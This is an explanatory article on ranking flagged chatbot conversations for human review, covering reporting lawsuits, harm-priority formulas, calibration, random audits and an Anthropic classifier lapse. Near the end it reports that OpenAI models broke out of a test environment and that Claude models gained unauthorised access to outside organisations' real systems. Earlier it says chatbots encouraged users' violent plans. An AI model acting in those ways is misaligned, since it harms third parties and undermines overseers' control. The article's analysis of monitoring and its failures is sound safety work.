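State officials and private citizens are taking related questions to court. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He demanded the company's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes, going back to March 2024 (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. On 1 June, Florida also became the first state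 to sue the company. In California, a woman alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

These cases could change how companies weigh the two kinds of mistake. Giansante argues that companies will tend not to act as long as they face no consequences for failing to report. If a few victims win large damages, the incentive could reverse, because a person who had an awkward visit from the police is much less likely to sue.

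### Who can challenge a mistake

A fact-checker's mistakes are relatively easy to challenge. The article sets out the evidence, so the person who made the claim or any reader can publicly dispute the verdict, and the fact-checker can correct it. If one organisation wrongly ignores a claim, another can still check it.

A banned chatbot user at least knows about the ban and can appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic each review their own users' appeals, and about one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeds. An adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company.

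A person whom OpenAI reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive, and by then OpenAI can't undo the report. The person has to rely on a lawyer and the courts, possibly with incomplete evidence. The logs that the Florida sheriff's office received contained the analyst's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about his client's case.

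The chatbot's replies might show that it had proposed a violent story and the user was playing along, or that it had encouraged a real plan. Moore and colleagues found such encouragement in a third of the cases where users disclosed violent thoughts. The replies might also embarrass the company, which is a good reason not to let it choose which side of the conversation the police see.

Nobody outside the company can challenge a wrongly dismissed flag. The user has no reason to complain, and the possible victim doesn't know that the flag exists. The analyst told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend didn't know what he had been writing there, so she could not have appealed if a reviewer had dismissed his case.

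## How would harm scores put a review queue in order, and how could the order be tested?

Social media companies have ranked posts for human review by formula for years. According to Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. Software handles most posts, and a formula decides which of the rest a person sees first. An AI company could copy much of this arrangement, but the formulas rely on view counts, and a private chat has almost no views.

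### Ranking by views

Lykouris and Weng describe a measure that Meta, Facebook's parent company, calls integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

A post predicted to get 50,000 more views outranks an equally severe one predicted to get 500. The constant stops a post with no predicted views from scoring zero.

A private answer has at most one future reader, so its score is almost entirely the constant times severity. The score would therefore rank private chats against each other by severity alone, without accounting for how many other users got the same answer. Where private chats rank against public posts would depend on the constant, as this invented example shows.

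| Case | Severity | Future views | Value if the constant is 10 | Value if the constant is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private threat to kill | 1,000 | 1 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Misleading political post | 5 | 20,000 | 100,050 | 105,000 |

Reviewers would see the political post long before the threat with the smaller constant, but the threat would come first by a wide margin with the larger one. A company that borrowed this formula would therefore be ranking its most serious private cases by a number that has nothing to do with them.

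Views also determine how much harm a delay does. Queueing researchers use the term holding cost, which here means the harm that builds up while a case waits for review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that platforms order their queues. The first ranks posts by their probability of breaking a rule. The second multiplies that probability by the views a post got in the last period, and the third multiplies it by the post's predicted future views.

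Neither view-based rule works well for a post whose future is uncertain. Suppose reviewers can check one post an hour, and each hour brings one text post and one video. Each text post does 2 units of harm an hour for five hours, or 10 in total. Each video does 3 units in its first hour. Half of the videos then do no more harm, and the other half go viral and do 6 units an hour for four more hours, so the average video does 15 in total.

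Ranking by current harm (3 against 2) or by expected total harm (15 against 10) puts the video first. Under either rule, reviewers would spend half their time on videos that were about to fade. They would do better to check the text, wait an hour, and open only the videos that had gone viral.

Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, built a ranking rule on this idea. It limits how much a prediction of future views can raise a post's priority. They tested it in simulations that combined real view histories from YouTube with invented probabilities that a video broke the rules. In these simulations, the rule let reviewers prevent the same number of harmful views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews.

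Harm from a private chat rarely builds up with each view, because it usually comes when the user acts. If a user writes on Monday that he will attack a colleague at noon on Friday, there may be no harm until Friday, when all of it happens at once. A rule based on the last hour's harm would score the case at zero until it was too late to prevent the attack.

Gocmen and colleagues mention a closer comparison, hospital patients whose condition may improve or worsen while they wait. But unlike a nurse, who can check on a waiting patient, a chatbot company learns nothing more about a user who has stopped typing. Waiting for more information is dangerous when a user has gone quiet, though it might be reasonable for someone who writes every day.

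### A formula for private harm

A ranking for private harm could start with severity. Severity alone would put every description of a killing at the top, including those in novels, so the company would multiply severity by the probability that the case is real. It would then multiply by the number of people affected, because an error that recurs in thousands of chats can do more total harm than a worse error that happens once.

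Reviewers can't undo harm that has already happened, so the formula should count only the share that review can still prevent. Finally, a case that takes an hour uses up time that could have gone to several shorter ones, so the company would divide by the number of minutes the review is likely to take:

priority = probability the case is real × people affected × harm per person × share of harm that review can still prevent ÷ reviewer minutes

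The result is the harm a reviewer can expect to prevent per minute. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar measure at Facebook called review value. Review value also accounts for severity and review time, but uses predicted views where this formula uses the number of people affected.

The numbers in the next table are invented, on a scale where a death counts as 1,000. A harm of 0.02 per person could therefore mean one death for every 50,000 people who get the wrong dosage, or a larger number of milder injuries. The political draft counts as a single harm of 5 to public debate as a whole.

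| Case | Probability real | People affected | Harm per person | Share still preventable | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack plan | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Wrong dosage answer, given 5,000 times | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Distressed teenager | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Draft of a political post | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.09 |

The attack plan comes first even though it is probably a false alarm. If the draft would get 20,000 views once published, ranking by expected views would put it first, followed by the dosage answer with its 5,000 readers. The attack plan and the teenager would tie for last. Ranking by the probability that a case is real would also put the draft first.

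The dosage answer ranks second only because the company knows how often it recurs. A reviewer who saw a single chat would enter 1 instead of 5,000, and the priority would be 0.0002. Software therefore has to estimate recurrence before ranking, and it should combine the 5,000 chats into one case so that reviewers don't review the same mistake repeatedly.

The formula multiplies its factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole priority zero. That is correct when there is nothing left to prevent, but dangerous when someone has entered zero to mean "don't know", so unknown values need a cautious estimate instead. FABLE's unweighted total avoids being zeroed by a single factor, but it also lets a harmless item score highly because it reaches many people.

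### What can still be prevented

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the time of the US Capitol riot, suggests a similar test for social media. It recommends that Meta report what share of a removed post's potential audience the removal kept from seeing it. If Facebook takes a post down after 95% of its audience has seen it, the removal raises the count of deleted posts but protects hardly anyone.

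In a private case, the preventable share depends on which remedy the company is willing to use. The attack plan's 0.6 assumes that the company would report a credible threat to the police. If the case fell below the company's referral threshold and the company could only ban the user, the share might be 0.05. The priority would then drop to 0.17, well below the teenager's.

A company that almost never reported threats could therefore conclude from its own formula that threats weren't worth reading. The low score would accurately reflect what the company was prepared to do, but it would be a better reason to reconsider its threshold for reporting than to skip the case. To guard against this, the company could calculate priority using the best remedy available in principle, and record separately how often it declines to use that remedy.

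The formula also ignores deadlines. Two attack plans with identical numbers both score 2.0, even if one is for tomorrow and the other is for next month. Reviewers could leave next month's plan for a few days and lose very little.

To put urgent cases in the right order, the company needs to estimate how much the preventable share would fall if a case waited another day. Suppose it would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 for tomorrow's attack and from 0.6 to 0.59 for next month's. A day's delay would add 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 units of expected harm in the first case and 1 unit in the second. This added harm is a holding cost that doesn't depend on views.

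### How easily the order changes

The attack plan stays first only if the chance that it is real is above 5%. At 2%, its priority falls to 0.4 and it drops to third, behind the teenager. Few people could confidently tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by reading a chat.

Software would have to be well calibrated for this, meaning that about 5% of the cases it scores at 5% turn out to be real. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared several ways of correcting the scores of models that screen prompts and answers. For prompts, the most effective method for most models was to measure the model's bias on a blank input and correct for it. For answers, adjusting the overall confidence of the scores helped more. A company might therefore need to calibrate its scores for users' messages separately from those for the chatbot's replies.

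Checking the calibration also requires many reviewed cases. Among 200 past cases with similar scores, about four would be real if the true rate was 2% and ten if it was 5%. If reviewers found seven, either rate would be plausible. Until it has more data, the company should probably assume the higher rate for threats to life, because a needless half-hour of reading does much less harm than a missed attack.

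Dividing by reviewer minutes can also distort the order. If the attack plan were spread over months of messages and took two hours to read, its priority would fall to 0.5, below the teenager's. People with long histories would always be at a disadvantage, including those whose chatbots had gradually reinforced their delusions.

A partial solution is to split the review into two stages. Reviewers would first spend five minutes on each case near the top of the queue, looking at passages chosen by software, and would then give only the worrying cases a full reading. The company would need a time estimate only for the second stage, when it already knew more about the danger.

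### One ranking or several lanes

The harm figures are the hardest part of the formula to defend. In the example, one death counts as much as 200 misleading political posts. Somebody could reasonably choose 20 or 20,000 instead, and data could not settle which figure is right.

A company can avoid many of these comparisons by giving each category its own queue and a fixed share of reviewer time, then ranking cases only within each queue. It would still have to decide how much time each queue gets, but it is easier for managers to discuss whether 40% of reviewer time should go to violence than whether a death is worth 1,000 units. Separate queues also make it easier to send cases to reviewers with the right expertise, since a specialist in child abuse may know very little about pathogens.

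Makhijani and colleagues simulated both arrangements for 51 Facebook queues, which they divided into groups A, B and C. Most of the cases with high review value were in A and C. In one arrangement, reviewers worked through A, then B, then C. In the other, they took 60% of their cases from A and C combined and 40% from B.

The strict ranking achieved more when there were few reviewers, because nearly all of them were working on A, but the fixed shares did better with more reviewers, who also reached the valuable cases in C. Part of that advantage comes from the strict ranking oddly placing B ahead of C. Still, the results suggest that a very small team should concentrate on its most dangerous category, and that a larger team has more to gain from covering several.

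Lanes need some spare capacity. In another of Makhijani and colleagues' examples, moving one queue to a different office raised reviewers' utilisation, the share of their working time spent on cases, from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from arrival to decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. When reviewers are almost always busy, even a short burst of new cases creates a backlog that takes a long time to clear. A self-harm lane with a target of under an hour, such as OpenAI's, therefore needs reviewers who are sometimes idle.

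With a single ranking, reviewers may also never reach the categories at the bottom. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated an organisation that receives reports of AI risks from ordinary users, organised groups of volunteers and experts, but has time for only half the work. They compared four ways of choosing reports.

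| How the organisation chooses | Average potential damage of the reports it handles |
|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, with a bonus for variety | 458 |
| At random | 205 |
| In order of arrival | 181 |

Reports chosen by priority had, on average, about three times the potential damage of those handled in order of arrival. The bonus for variety lowered that average by about 18%.

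In the simulation, people could also report less when nobody acted on their reports. Ranking by priority favoured the experts, so ordinary users lost interest, and the problems that mattered mainly to ordinary users returned. These results partly follow from the assumptions, since Cebrian and colleagues assigned more potential damage to the problems experts reported. But a chatbot company could easily see the same effect if users reported bad answers and never heard back.

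Their priority score is ln(1 + accessibility × damage), where accessibility is how easily somebody could encounter or exploit the problem. The logarithm keeps a few extreme cases from dominating, which can be a disadvantage, for example when ranking threats to life. A product of 1,000 scores 6.9 and a product of 50 scores 3.9. If two of the smaller problems together take as long to review as the larger one, the rule puts the pair first (7.9 in total), although the larger problem is 20 times as bad as either.

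Cebrian and colleagues then applied the score to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content. They estimated damage from how toxic the language was and accessibility from the number of turns in the conversation. A working review queue would need better measures, because an obscene limerick would outrank calmly worded instructions for growing a pathogen.

A company could combine lanes with a single ranking by guaranteeing each lane a minimum amount of reviewer time and using the formula to allocate the rest. Managers could also compare the priority at which reviewers stop reading in each lane. If reviewers in one lane are opening cases with a priority of 0.3 while cases at 2.0 go unread in another, either some reviewers should move to the second lane or the harm figures are wrong.

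### Whether people and models agree

Two reviewers using the same formula can produce different queues if they enter different numbers. If one rates the harm to the distressed teenager at 100 and the other at 1,000, the case's priority rises from 0.67 to 6.7 and it moves from third place to first.

Researchers have published more on whether people and models agree about which claims are worth checking than on whether they agree about severity. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) compares models' choices with human labels for two sets of statements, one from the 2016 US presidential debates and one on various subjects. It measures agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

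| Model | Debates: all statements | Debates: check-worthy only | Mixed: all statements | Mixed: check-worthy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Most of the statements weren't worth checking, and the models did much better on those than on the rest. An overall score of 0.84 would therefore make a model look more useful for a review queue than it was, because a queue depends on how well the model identifies the statements that are worth checking.

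Amatya and colleagues also tested a way to correct the scores. For each new statement, their method finds the most similar statements that people have already labelled, then adjusts the new score by the average difference between the model's scores and the human labels for those statements. This raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.86 to 0.90 on the mixed set and helped several small models far more. The method also gave each score a range that should have been right 95% of the time. On average across the models, the ranges were right only 47% to 69% of the time, so reviewers can't rely on them to show how uncertain a score is.

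An AI company couldn't simply reuse a check-worthiness model. This study's instructions tell the model to rate society-wide claims very highly and personal stories very low, so a message about one man's plan to hurt his former girlfriend would go to the bottom of the queue.

The company could adapt the correction method to severity, but it would first need consistent human scores. It could ask two reviewers to rate the same 200 cases independently and count how many appear in both top 20s. This overlap matters more than whether the reviewers chose the same numbers, because if one always gives scores twice as high as the other's, they will still put the cases in the same order. Where they disagree about the order, discussing those cases may show that one reviewer noticed something the other missed.

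### Replaying old cases

Makhijani and colleagues test a new order by simulating it on past cases. Their simulator uses each case's arrival time, the reviewers' decisions, the time each review took and the views the post went on to receive. It runs the same cases through a different order and compares the results. A live experiment is harder to interpret because reviewers work on several queues. If a new order keeps them busy in one queue, cases elsewhere wait longer, including those in the comparison group.

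An AI company could replay a month of flagged conversations in the same way and estimate how much harm reviewers would have prevented by the end of each day. It would have to estimate when each user might have acted, since there are no view counts to replay.

The main weakness is that human decisions exist only for cases people have read. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. Suppose the old order always put calm questions about biology near the bottom, so nobody read them. A new order that moved them up would get no credit for the dangerous ones, because the records wouldn't show which ones were dangerous. Software trained on reviewers' decisions would have the same gap and might keep giving those questions low scores.

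Lykouris and Weng propose an extra queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for training the software, limited to one post at a time so that it doesn't take up too much reviewer time. Those labels should improve the software, but they can't show how many cases the company is missing, because the posts in the extra queue aren't typical of the unread ones. Reviewers have to read some randomly chosen cases to estimate that number.

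### Reading a random sample

Suppose software flags 100,000 conversations in a month. Reviewers read the 2,000 with the highest priority and find 400 real cases, so precision is 20%. They then read 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the other 98,000 and find five real cases.

Five in 1,000 is 0.5%, which suggests about 490 real cases among the 98,000. Recall is therefore about 400 ÷ (400 + 490), or 45%. Without the random sample, the company would not have known that it had probably missed more real cases than it found.

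The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only five cases. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or roughly 160 to 1,140 missed cases, so recall could be from 26% to 72%. If reviewers read 4,000 random conversations and found 20 real cases, the range for recall would narrow to between 35% and 57%. But 4,000 is twice as many conversations as they read from the top of the queue, so a company might prefer to read 1,000 a month and combine four months, as long as the software and the mix of users hadn't changed much.

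The number of missed cases is also a poor measure of their severity. All five might be harmless attempts to get round the rules, or one might be a plan to kill somebody. Reviewers should score the audited cases on the same harm scale as the rest, so that the company can estimate how much harm it missed as well as how many cases.

A random audit intrudes on users' privacy. In this example, reviewers would read 995 conversations that turned out to be harmless and that the software hadn't ranked as urgent. Hiding users' names until a reviewer finds something serious would reduce the intrusion, as would using software to remove personal details that don't affect the decision.

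Even this audit covers only flagged conversations. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations that had never been flagged and found nothing, the rate of real cases could still be as high as about 0.3%. Among 100 million unflagged conversations, that could mean up to about 300,000 real cases. People can't read enough to rule that out, so a company would need a different model to search a much larger sample first.

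### Eleven months without flags

A queue can also be short because the detection software isn't running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on conversations in the systems Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those systems and generated some 133 million exchanges.

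According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the failure stayed hidden because a setting intended for internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers had no flags to rank, and a random audit of flagged cases would have had nothing to sample.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the model's defences. Staff checked the 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

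There is no sign that the lapse led to harm, although the search would have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to recognise. The lack of flags was not evidence of safety. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's main concern was the likelihood of other, similar mistakes.

Another search of old records did find harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own past cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems.

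A company could catch a silent failure much sooner by planting test cases. Every day, staff would send a few invented conversations about weapons, threats and self-harm through each route that real users and contractors take, then check that each conversation reached the right place in the queue. If a test conversation about a pathogen produced no flag, engineers could start looking for the fault that day.

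Planted cases can also test the later stages of a system. Anthropic uses software to monitor how its own staff use Claude, and a second stage filters out false alarms before researchers read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the real problems. Researchers could not have detected this from the 50 cases alone.
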